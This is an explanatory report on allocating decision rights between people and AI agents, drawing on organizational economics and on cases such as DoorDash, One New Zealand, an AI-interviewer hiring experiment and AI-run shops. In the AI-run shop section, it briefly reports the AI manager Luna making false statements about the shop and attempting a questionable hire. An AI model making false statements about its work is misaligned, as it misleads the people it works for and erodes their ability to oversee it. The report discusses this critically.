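# Allocating decision rights between people and AI agents: what organizational economics says

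## Decision rights, formal authority and real authority

A decision right is the recognized power to settle a given question for an organization, such as whether a customer gets a refund, how much milk a shop orders or who runs a branch. Every firm divides these rights among its owners, managers and staff, sometimes in writing and often by habit. Organizational economists, who study how firms arrange their work internally, have asked for decades who should hold which right and what a firm loses when it allocates them badly. Firms now face the same question about software, because AI systems have begun to make purchases on their own.

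In this report, the principal is the person or firm on whose behalf someone makes a decision, and who can assign the right to make it. The delegate is the person or AI system that receives that right. Economists usually call the delegate the "agent", but that word is now easily confused with "AI agent".

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. A person holds such a right, which has no moral sense here, only if their decision takes effect, so an expert whose advice the boss is free to ignore does not hold it. Holding a decision right is also different from ownership. A machine operator may have the right to run and maintain a machine, but not to sell it and keep the proceeds. Jensen and Meckling argue that this difference explains much of the trouble firms have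 with delegation. In a market, people who could make better use of a right tend to buy it. Employees cannot trade their decision rights with one another, so somebody in the firm has to assign each right deliberately.

### Why an owner cannot take every decision

Human attention is limited. As Jensen and Meckling point out, people spend time and effort receiving, storing, processing and passing on knowledge, and no one person can hold more than a small fraction of what a large firm needs to know. An opportunity may also disappear while the person at the top is still absorbing the facts.

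Suppose a chain has 200 shops and each receives 20 refund requests a day, or 4,000 in total. At three minutes each, they take 200 hours to judge, which is a full working day for 25 people. An owner who insisted on judging every refund would do nothing else all day and still leave nearly all the customers waiting.

If a shop lets its clerk decide what to do about a broken kettle, the customer gets an answer at the counter from someone who has seen it. Delegation speeds up decisions and uses information that would be hard to pass up the hierarchy. Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that it also encourages initiative, because people have more reason to find out what the options are when they know a superior will not overturn their choice.

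Delegating a decision reduces the principal's control over it. The delegate may choose something the principal would not have chosen, because it brings the delegate a private benefit, helps their career or takes less work. A shop manager might order too much fresh food every day, because customers complain to the manager about empty shelves while the firm pays for the waste. Jensen and Meckling therefore separate the problem of who should exercise a right from the problem of making sure that the holder uses it for the organization's purposes. Giving the right to the best-informed person can make the second problem worse, because that person sometimes also has the most to gain from a bad decision.

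### Formal and real authority

An organization chart shows who has the right to decide, but it is a poor guide to who actually decides. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

Suppose a manager must approve every large repair in a group of buildings. An engineer inspects a boiler and proposes replacing it. The manager has never seen the boiler, has thirty other proposals waiting, and approves the replacement. The manager has formal authority over the repair, and the engineer has real authority. Approving the proposal need not be negligent, since a manager who rejected it without knowing more, or picked a different replacement from a catalogue, would probably do worse.

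Aghion and Tirole's core argument is that a superior can always reverse a subordinate, but will refrain when the subordinate is much better informed and their aims do not conflict too much. If the manager learned that the engineer took commissions from a boiler maker, it would no longer be sensible to sign without checking. Once superiors know the facts themselves, they use their formal authority to pick the option that suits the principal best. Aghion and Tirole build a mathematical model on this idea, in which each side chooses how hard to work at becoming informed.

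The pattern repeats at every level of a large company. In Aghion and Tirole's example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects. Overload makes this worse, because a boss who keeps authority over too many matters has little time to study any of them and approves many proposals that a better-informed boss would have refused. Trying to keep every decision can therefore leave the boss in real control of fewer of them. Urgency has a similar effect, because it leaves no time to study a proposal thoroughly.

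The gap between formal and real authority matters to anyone who sets up an AI system from the official rules. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a consumer goods company that uses an AI agent to pre-approve discount requests. The company configures the agent's permissions from the roles recorded in its software. The agent can then correctly block a new regional director who lacks permission, but it cannot recognise that staff rely on someone else for these decisions, a person with no formal authority in the system. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show how a firm could follow its own documented policy exactly and still bypass the person whose judgement the policy depended on.

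### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying or ordering, rather than only returning text. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) similarly distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions, from agents, which can search for products, compare prices and complete the purchase.

Much of the AI that firms adopted earlier only predicts or advises. It estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent, or ranks job applicants, and a person acts on the result. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, start from uses like these and ask when the AI itself should hold formal authority. The older theories did not consider that possibility because, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes, they largely predate modern AI.

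An AI has some advantages as a delegate. Athey and colleagues observe that developers can design it not to avoid risk, and that once built, it can look into each case with no significant effort, whereas a person has to be motivated to do so. But somebody must first put the firm's objectives into a form the AI can use, which is hard, and the data may leave out things a person on the spot can see. Their examples are an unusual street layout around construction work, which a truck driver may handle better than a self-driving system, and qualities in a job applicant that do not appear on a CV.

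Being able to act is different from having the right to decide. A firm can connect an AI agent to its ordering system and still require a person to approve every order. And a program that only ranks applicants may have a good deal of real authority if the hiring manager always interviews the top five without reading the other applications.

AI agents already make some consequential decisions inside firms. The American delivery company DoorDash has automated 90% of the purchasing for hundreds of its DashMart stores with software from the startup Atomic, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). Employees handle the exceptions that the software flags. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents in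 one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organizations.

Those percentages count firms that use agents widely, not firms that let agents decide. The difference may be large in retail. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (July 2026) reported that 90% of retailers limit AI agents to look-up access, which lets them retrieve information but not execute anything. DoorDash is probably well ahead of most retailers in this respect.

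### A retailer with four decisions to place

The running example is an invented retailer with 200 shops and an AI agent that could take over decisions about refunds, stock orders, supplier contracts and the hiring of shop managers. The retailer is the principal. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Decision | Who decides now | How many | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Shop staff | 4,000 a day | $30 |
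| Stock orders | Shop managers | 200 a day | $5,000 |
| Supplier contracts | Buyers at head office | 120 a year | $3 million |
| Hiring of shop managers | Regional managers | 40 a year | A shop with yearly sales of $2.5 million |

A wrong refund costs the firm about $30, and the next refund decision comes within seconds. A wrong supplier contract sets the price of thousands of later stock orders. A poor shop manager may do damage for a year before the sales figures show it, and some of that damage, such as good staff leaving, will never be attributed to the manager.

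Handing all four to an AI is plausible. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, written for the World Economic Forum, Duet describes two experiments in which the startup Andon Labs put one AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agents handled prices, stock, suppliers and hiring, including job interviews. They kept the businesses running from day to day, but the café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu, and the shop's agent struggled to set prices that fitted demand.

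Duet treats these as failures of governance, caused by loose objectives and unclear boundaries. That seems only partly right, because a spending limit would have made the café's useless order smaller but no more useful. Two businesses are also too few to tell how much of the trouble better rules would have prevented and how much came from the agents' lack of judgement.

### The forms an allocation can take

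Firms have more choices than keeping a decision or giving it away. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, describes a growing tendency among researchers to treat decision authority as a continuum between people and AI agents. Five points along it are enough for most purposes. For the retailer's stock orders they look like this:

1. The person decides alone. The shop manager checks the shelves and writes the order, and the AI has no part in it.
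2. The AI advises. It forecasts next week's sales, and the manager writes the order with or without regard to the forecast.
3. The AI proposes and a person ratifies. The AI drafts the whole order, but nothing goes to the supplier until the manager approves it. Ratification means approving or rejecting a proposal before anyone carries it out.
4. The AI decides within limits. Orders of up to, say, $8,000 go straight to the supplier, and larger ones go to a person.
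5. The AI decides alone. Every order goes out without anyone's approval, though the firm can read the records afterwards and take the right back.

In the first three forms, a person keeps formal authority over every order. In the fourth, the AI has formal authority over orders below the limit, and a person has it over orders above it. In the fifth, the AI has formal authority over every order. A firm can choose a different form for each kind of decision. For example, the retailer might well let the AI settle refunds within limits but only advise on hiring.

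Advice and ratification both formally leave the final decision to a person, but they require quite different work. A manager who receives a forecast still has to think about the shop to write an order. If the manager instead receives a finished order, approving it takes one click, while changing it requires working out what is wrong with it.

In October 2026 Walmart announced that customers who shop through an AI agent would be able to either approve every purchase (ratification) or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit they set, such as $50, $100 or $200. The Straits Times reported that Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The customer is the principal here, but a firm could set the same rule for its own purchasing.

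The limit does not have to be a sum of money. At DoorDash, people step in when the software flags an exception. This can catch an odd but cheap order that a spending limit would let through. But if the AI itself judges what is exceptional, a bad order that it classifies as ordinary never reaches a person, even if a spending limit would have caught it.

Whichever form a firm picks, writing it down helps. Duet describes one template, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which records in one place what an agent may do, in which contexts, under what conditions and with what oversight. Such a record settles formal authority, but real authority depends on what people do with the time they have. Suppose the retailer chooses ratification and sends all 200 of the day's stock orders to one employee at head office. Checking them takes six hours and forty minutes at two minutes an order, but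 only a little over an hour at twenty seconds an order. At the faster pace, the employee is in the same position as the manager with the boiler, because the AI decides what the shops will stock even though the employee must still sign.

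## Splitting the work into decisions that can be assigned separately

Purchasing at the retailer includes several separate decisions, such as which suppliers to invite, which offer to accept, how much each shop orders, whether to pay an invoice that doesn't match the delivery, and when to drop a supplier. A firm that lets an AI agent "handle purchasing" gives it the right to make all of these decisions, probably without having thought about most of them.

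To get a usable list, the firm can write each decision as a question that somebody settles, and note how often it comes up. For example, it would list "Does this shop order 40 or 60 crates of milk for Thursday?" rather than "supplier relations". Two questions belong on separate lines if different people could settle them without redoing each other's work. Choosing a dairy and paying its invoices can be listed separately, but the price and volume of milk belong together because the dairy will quote a lower price for a larger volume.

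### Four stages of one decision

A firm can also divide a single decision by stages. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish four, which look like this for one of the retailer's supplier contracts:

1. Initiation means producing proposals. A buyer sees that the milk contract expires in March, asks dairies for offers, negotiates and recommends one of them.
2. Ratification comes next. The purchasing director approves the recommended dairy or sends the buyer back.
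3. Implementation means carrying out what the director has ratified. The buyer signs the contract and sets the dairy up in the ordering system.
4. Monitoring means measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly. The finance team compares the contract's results with the buyer's forecast, and the comparison affects the buyer's bonus.

Monitoring here means checking whether the buyer's recommendations turn out as well as promised. Chasing the dairy over late deliveries is instead part of running the contract. If the buyer is an AI agent, the firm has no bonus to adjust, but it can give the agent more or less authority.

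Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They argue that a firm should assign the two to different people when those managing a decision bear little of the resulting gain or loss. Suppose a buyer picks an expensive dairy because its sales manager is a friend, which costs the retailer's owners $200,000 a year and the buyer nothing. If the buyer also approved the contract and reported on its results, the owners might never find out. Accountants apply the same idea when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not receive or record the payments.

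Separating decision management from decision control still allows one person to manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive hold of both for the same decision. Fama and Jensen also accept that combining the two is efficient in a small firm where one or two people have nearly all the relevant knowledge. Those people usually own the business, so they bear the losses from their own mistakes. An AI agent owns nothing and bears no losses, so this safeguard is missing if it holds all four stages of a decision. Fama and Jensen worried mainly about self-interest, but a second party can also catch honest mistakes.

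Their evidence is indirect. They compare large corporations, professional partnerships, customer-owned financial firms and nonprofits, and find that all of them have boards that ratify and monitor managers' decisions. They infer that the arrangement survives because it works. The inference is reasonable, but the law often requires a board, which makes finding one everywhere weaker support.

### Applying the stages to supplier contracts

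The retailer could plausibly start by letting the AI initiate and implement supplier contracts, while the purchasing director ratifies them and the finance team monitors them.

This leaves the AI with more influence than the word "proposal" suggests. If it looks at 40 dairies and shows the director three, the director will never hear about a good regional dairy that the AI dropped for filling in a form badly. The retailer can reduce this problem by dividing initiation further, so that a buyer writes the criteria before the search begins and the AI has to list every dairy it rejected, with the reason.

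The finance team must also get its figures from a source other than the AI. If it judges the contracts from the AI's summaries, the AI is like the clerk who both sends the bills and records the payments. The team can avoid this by using delivery records from the warehouse and payment records from the bank.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and possible loss

A $30 refund does not need four decision stages with different holders, so the firm needs a way to tell which decisions do. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer. Risk is low when a mistake does little damage and the firm can reverse it. The briefing's examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents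 in early 2026.

| Kind of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One New Zealand | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | AI builds the list, and marketing staff review it before launch |
| Consequential | Low | High | Acting for customers, such as upgrading a plan | AI acts within set limits, and people manage exceptions |
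| Exploratory | High | Low | Ideas and content for campaigns | AI generates options, and marketing staff choose |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | AI analyses and recommends, and people decide |

The "consequential" row is the most useful because it goes against the habit of reserving every expensive decision for a person. One New Zealand's leaders set a rule that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and used it to decide which customer interactions to automate. At the retailer, paying a $400,000 invoice that exactly matches the order and the delivery record takes very little judgement, much less than deciding whether a $2 snack will suit one neighbourhood.

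MIT CISR also divides each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Fama and Jensen do not treat it as a separate step, but it matters more with AI because somebody has to state the objective before the agent starts. At One New Zealand, the business units do the framing, and no agent is used without a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial accounts.

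The matrix is based on 30 interviews (29 according to a note under it) with 27 executives at nine companies. One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself. The briefing reports that AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app, but not how many of those answers were right. It also doesn't compare firms that sorted their decisions this way with firms that did not. The matrix is a sensible way to organise a discussion, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better allocations.

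When the retailer assesses the risk of letting the AI decide refunds, it should estimate the loss from all the decisions the AI would make before anyone spotted an error. A single refund is low-risk, but if the AI misread the returns policy and wrongly granted 5% of the 4,000 daily requests, the error would cost $6,000 a day, and $168,000 if nobody noticed for four weeks.

### Adding verifiability and reversibility

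*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Two of them fill gaps in the matrix. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check the result. A mathematical proof is easy to verify with the right software, while open-ended research is not. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. An email, for example, is reversible only until it is sent. MIT CISR counts reversibility as part of risk, but two decisions of the same size can differ greatly in how reversible they are. A buyer can return a $5,000 order of tinned tomatoes to the warehouse, but not a $5,000 order of strawberries.

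The entries below are illustrative judgements about the retailer's four decisions.

| Decision | How clear is the right answer? | Loss from one mistake | When can someone check it? | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Usually clear | About $30 | Within minutes, from the receipt and the item | A refusal easily, a payment rarely |
| Stock order | Fairly clear | Up to $5,000 | Within days, from sales and waste | Until the supplier dispatches it |
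| Supplier contract | Often unclear | Part of $3 million | After months, and only by estimating what others would have charged | At a cost |
| Hiring a shop manager | Very unclear | A bad year for a shop | After about a year, imperfectly | Slowly and painfully |

The refund row suggests that a decision can also be split by its answer, with different holders for "yes" and "no" where needed. The firm can correct a wrong refusal with an apology and a payment, but it will rarely get money back from a customer. In hiring, the firm eventually learns how the people it hired performed, but never how the people it rejected would have done. An AI that turned away good applicants could therefore continue for years without producing any evidence of a problem.

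Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a task should be delegated only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be checked. For a milk contract, a checklist can establish whether an offer meets the specification, and a public register can establish whether the dairy holds its food safety certificate, so both pieces can go to the AI. The retailer cannot check at signing whether the dairy will still be reliable in two years, however finely it divides the question, so under this rule that judgment stays with a person.

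When a decision is split, each piece may pass its check while the whole is a mistake, and the rule doesn't account for this. For example, the retailer might sign three sound milk contracts with three dairies that all depend on the same processing plant. Someone has to look at the contracts together. Tomašev and colleagues based their framework on earlier research on delegation, in organizations and in computer science, and did not test it in an experiment. As with the MIT CISR matrix, a firm can use the framework to decide what to ask about a decision, but it includes no measured results from following the answers.

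### Hiring where AI interviews and people decide

There is strong evidence for one division of labour, in which an AI agent interviews job applicants and a human decides whether to make an offer. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

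Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, against 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The share who started the job was 6.62% against 5.63%, and the share still employed after a month was 5.42% against 4.62%. The relative gains are 12%, 18% and 17%, though each amounts to about one applicant in a hundred. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI's interviews to be worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were slightly more likely to still be there after a month (60% against 57%). One would expect the opposite if the recruiters had simply become more lenient towards applicants they had not met. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

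The AI seems to have done better because it was more thorough. Its median interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the human recruiters. However, 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% ended because of technical problems. Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

When the AI conducted the interview, recruiters gave the interview score less weight and the language test more than when they did the interview themselves. They also took longer to decide. Among people the firm eventually hired through its remote process, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. This delay was longer than the time saved in scheduling, and it is an early sign of how much time review takes.

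In Fama and Jensen's terms, the AI took over part of initiation while people kept ratification. But using AI interviewers also separated interviewing from judging, which the same recruiter did when people conducted the interviews. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that separation, and the experiment can't show how much. It also had no group in which the AI made the hiring decision, so it supports letting AI interview but doesn't show that people should keep the final say.

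*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian suggests that current voice AI best suits high-volume, structured roles. The retailer hires only 40 shop managers a year, and the job is not entry-level, so the retailer would be applying the result well outside the conditions that were studied. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, which the paper discloses.

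### Shops where one agent holds nearly every stage

The startup Andon Labs tried the opposite arrangement at the café and shop that Duet described as failures of governance. For the shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna chose the stock, prices and staff, designed the brand and set the opening hours. At the café, the lead agent handled a barista's hiring from the advertisement to the offer without human involvement (Fortune, 2026).

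Much of this worked. The shop opened with staff and products and made sales, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September 2026 that the employees were satisfied. But the shop was losing money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes false statements by Luna about the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

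Luna's most instructive failure involved an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action until people at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

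People prompted the decision to fire the employee, ratified it and implemented it, while Luna made the recommendation. News reports nevertheless called this the first time an AI had fired a person. The problem arose when Luna was enforcing the policy alone, because nobody else routinely checked whether it applied its own rules. As a safeguard, Andon Labs has formally employed all the staff itself from the start, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

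Combining the stages may not have caused the losses, since many new gift shops with human managers lose money too. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* from December 2026 shows it running on Claude Fable 5.2. A stronger model may well forget fewer policies, but the shop will still depend on somebody outside to notice when it forgets one.

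### Decisions that the law keeps with people

For some decisions on the list, the law limits the firm's choice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, a firm relying on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

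Having a person sign off at the end is not enough to avoid the rule. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. In effect, the court considered real as well as formal authority over the loan decision.

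The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. An employer that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to make each decision, so a firm could comply with its oversight rules and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

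The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring, to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewording Article 22. A firm that hires in the EU should check which dates and wording are in force before relying on either change.

Most of the retailer's list is unaffected. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so stock orders and most supplier contracts fall outside Article 22. Refusing a $30 refund will seldom affect a customer significantly enough to be covered, although a customer with a legal right to the money might argue otherwise. Hiring is clearly covered if the shops are in the EU. If 50 people apply for each of the 40 posts, the AI ranks them, and the regional manager reads only the top five applications for each post, a person still chooses every new shop manager,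 but 1,800 applicants a year are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The retailer's list therefore needs a separate line for rejecting applicants, assigned to a named person who has time to read the applications.

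## Finding out who has the knowledge a decision needs

Once the retailer has a list of separate decisions, it needs to find out who knows enough to make each one well. Whoever orders milk for a shop's Thursday delivery should know how much is left in the fridge, how much sold last Thursday and whether the school across the road is on holiday. Head office has the sales figure in a database, but probably only someone in the shop knows about the school.

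### Specific and general knowledge

Jensen and Meckling classify knowledge by how hard it is to pass from one person to another. General knowledge, such as prices and quantities, is easy to pass on, while specific knowledge, such as a feel for one shop's customers, is hard. Most knowledge falls between these extremes, and new technology can change how hard it is to pass on.

Knowledge has been passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Someone who has bought a physics textbook does not yet know physics. Summaries can also leave out what the decision-maker needs. Jensen and Meckling give the example of empty space on cargo ships, drawing on a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. The total is easy to report, but a merchant needs to know which ship has room and where it is.

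Some knowledge is hard to pass on even though each fact in it is easy to state. A shop manager could tell head office in one sentence that the road outside will be closed on Friday. But the manager knows hundreds of such facts, and nobody can say in advance which of them will matter for a particular order. To be safe, the manager would have to report them all, and head office would never use most of the reports. Jensen and Meckling therefore count the cost of transferring all of this knowledge, not just the fact that turns out to matter.

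Specific knowledge exists at every level of a firm. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, and a chief financial officer knows how much debt the firm can safely carry. The entries below are illustrative judgements about the retailer.

| Decision | Easy to pass on | Hard to pass on | Who has the hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Receipt, date of purchase | Condition of the returned item | Shop staff |
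| Stock order | Sales, deliveries, prices | What customers asked for and did not find | Shop manager |
| Supplier contract | Offers, volumes, late deliveries | How a supplier treats its customers in a shortage | Buyers at head office |
| Hiring a shop manager | CVs, test scores | What the shop's staff need from a manager | Regional manager |

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

A firm can bring knowledge and decision rights together by sending the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or by giving that right to whoever has the knowledge. With an AI agent, the firm usually has to do both, because the agent starts with neither the right nor the local knowledge. A shop manager who is given the right to order stock, by contrast, already knows the shop.

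The best-informed person may not share the firm's aims, so the firm has two costs to weigh when it assigns a decision right. Jensen and Meckling imagine moving the right down from the chief executive one level at a time. The cost of poor information, which includes gathering facts and the bad decisions people make without them, falls as the right gets closer to the people who have the knowledge. Meanwhile, the cost of differing aims rises. It includes the firm's control system and the losses that system fails to prevent.

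Write *I(d)* for the cost of poor information when the right sits *d* levels below the chief executive, and *A(d)* for the cost of differing aims. The best level is the one that minimises

*I(d) + A(d)*.

At that level, moving the decision right slightly further down would reduce the losses from poor information by as much as it would increase the losses from differing aims. Neither loss is usually zero, so even a firm that places a decision perfectly should expect some bad decisions from both causes.

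### The stock order with and without the shop's data

Consider one shop's stock orders over a week, which come to about $35,000 of goods. The costs below are illustrative.

| Who decides | Poor information | Differing aims | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office planner | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Shop manager | $50 | $250 | $300 |
| AI with the shop's data | $200 | $80 | $280 |
| AI without the shop's data | $450 | $80 | $530 |

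The planner knows the chain's promotions but little about this shop, and so orders too much of some products and too little of others. The planner's zero for differing aims is a simplification, since planners also care about their careers. The manager knows the shop well but over-orders to keep the shelves full. The AI's $80 allows for instructions that capture the firm's aims imperfectly, and the firm has to estimate that amount separately.

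The AI is the cheapest choice when it has the shop's sales, stock, waste and delivery records, but the same AI is the most expensive choice without them, and the manager should then keep the decision. If the AI does the ordering, the data are worth $2.6 million a year to the retailer across 200 shops. For a firm that is comparing AI products before checking what data it can supply to them, the choice of product may matter less than the data.

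The AI costs only $20 a week less per shop than the manager, or $208,000 a year less for the whole chain. Since the $200 has to include the cost of collecting the data, an unexpected $30 per shop per week for scanning waste would make the manager less expensive. The retailer could also use the AI as an adviser. If its forecasts cut the manager's information cost from $50 to $20, the manager's total would fall to $270, below the AI's $280.

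Jensen and Meckling conclude that information technology can either centralise or decentralise decisions, depending on whose knowledge it makes easier to move. They cite two retailers as examples. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system that collected sales information from its shops and sent back instructions on when to bake and when to call in extra staff. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". The department store chain J.C. Penney instead used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who chose what would suit local tastes.

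An AI agent only partly fits their picture of levels. In a hierarchy of people, moving a decision closer to the shop's knowledge usually means giving it to someone whose aims are further from the chief executive's. An AI can receive both the shop's records and head office's instructions. In the table, it has the lowest total because it does fairly well on both information and alignment with the firm, though it is best on neither.

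### Passing hard problems upward

In the stock-order table, every week is alike, but many decisions are easy in some cases and hard in others, and nobody can tell which until someone tries. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled how a firm should organise such work. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the research that followed. Teaching everyone to solve every problem is expensive, and most people would rarely use what they had learned. It is cheaper for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to a specialist, who then spends time only on the hard cases.

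The number of workers one specialist can support follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a worker can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up, and each request for help takes up a fraction *h* of the specialist's time, whether or not the specialist knows the answer. The specialist can then support

*n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))* workers.

If workers solve 80% of their problems alone and refer the rest to a specialist, who spends a tenth as long on each request as a worker spends attempting a problem, one specialist can support 50 workers. If the specialist can solve 95% of all problems, these 51 people solve 47.5 problems in the time a worker takes to attempt one. Working separately, they would solve about 41. If the workers could solve 90% alone, one specialist could support 100 of them.

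*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to a model of this kind. An AI agent in the model solves the same problems as a person with the same knowledge, but firms can run as many copies of it as computing power allows. The effects of adding AI depend on how much it knows.

If the AI knows about as much as a worker did before, it takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable specialists move to the problems it cannot solve. Some of the better workers become specialists. The remaining workers must ask less knowledgeable people for help, so they solve fewer problems. An AI that knows as much as a specialist has the opposite effect on jobs. It answers the least knowledgeable workers' questions, and the weakest human specialists return to routine work.

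Ide and Talamàs also compare AI that can act on its own with AI that may only advise. Total output is higher when the AI can act, because it can then do routine work as well as answer questions. Advice-only AI benefits the least knowledgeable workers more, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. These results are for a whole economy, and the model leaves out differences in aims, so they do not show that a single retailer should let its AI act.

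If the retailer used the AI as a worker, it would write the day's 200 stock orders and pass the hard ones to a planner. If it passed on 10% and each took fifteen minutes, the planner would need five hours a day. At 20%, the planner would need ten hours, and the firm would have to hire a second planner. If the retailer used the AI as a specialist, managers would write the orders and ask it about unusual cases, such as how much ice to buy before a heatwave.

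The model assumes that workers notice when they cannot solve a problem, which is the assumption most likely to fail for stock orders. An AI that has no information about Friday's road closure will not find the order difficult, so it will write an ordinary order instead of passing the problem on. The model also places all problems on one scale from easy to hard, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. But an AI could be excellent at forecasting demand in a heatwave and still not know that a fridge is broken.

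*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which part of the work is done by an AI that sometimes gives wrong answers that look right. People have to check its work, and they can only check what they understand. When the AI takes over workers' tasks, the modeled firm does best by hiring fewer but more knowledgeable workers. As the AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. A retailer that let its AI write the orders and then replaced experienced shop managers with cheaper staff could therefore lose the people able to spot the AI's mistakes.

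### What studies of firms have found

Most evidence on whether technology moves decisions up or down the hierarchy comes from technology older than AI agents. *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2007) starts from the idea that headquarters can learn about a new technology by watching other firms use it. Where few similar firms have tried it, a local manager is more likely to know something headquarters does not. In three datasets on French and British firms from the 1990s, the paper found more decentralization among firms close to the technological frontier, firms in more varied industries, and young firms.

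These are correlations, and young firms may delegate for other reasons. Still, the idea applies to the retailer. If 190 of its shops are in similar suburbs, it can predict what any one of them will sell fairly well from the records of the others. But the manager of a new shop in an airport has knowledge that the other shops' data cannot replace.

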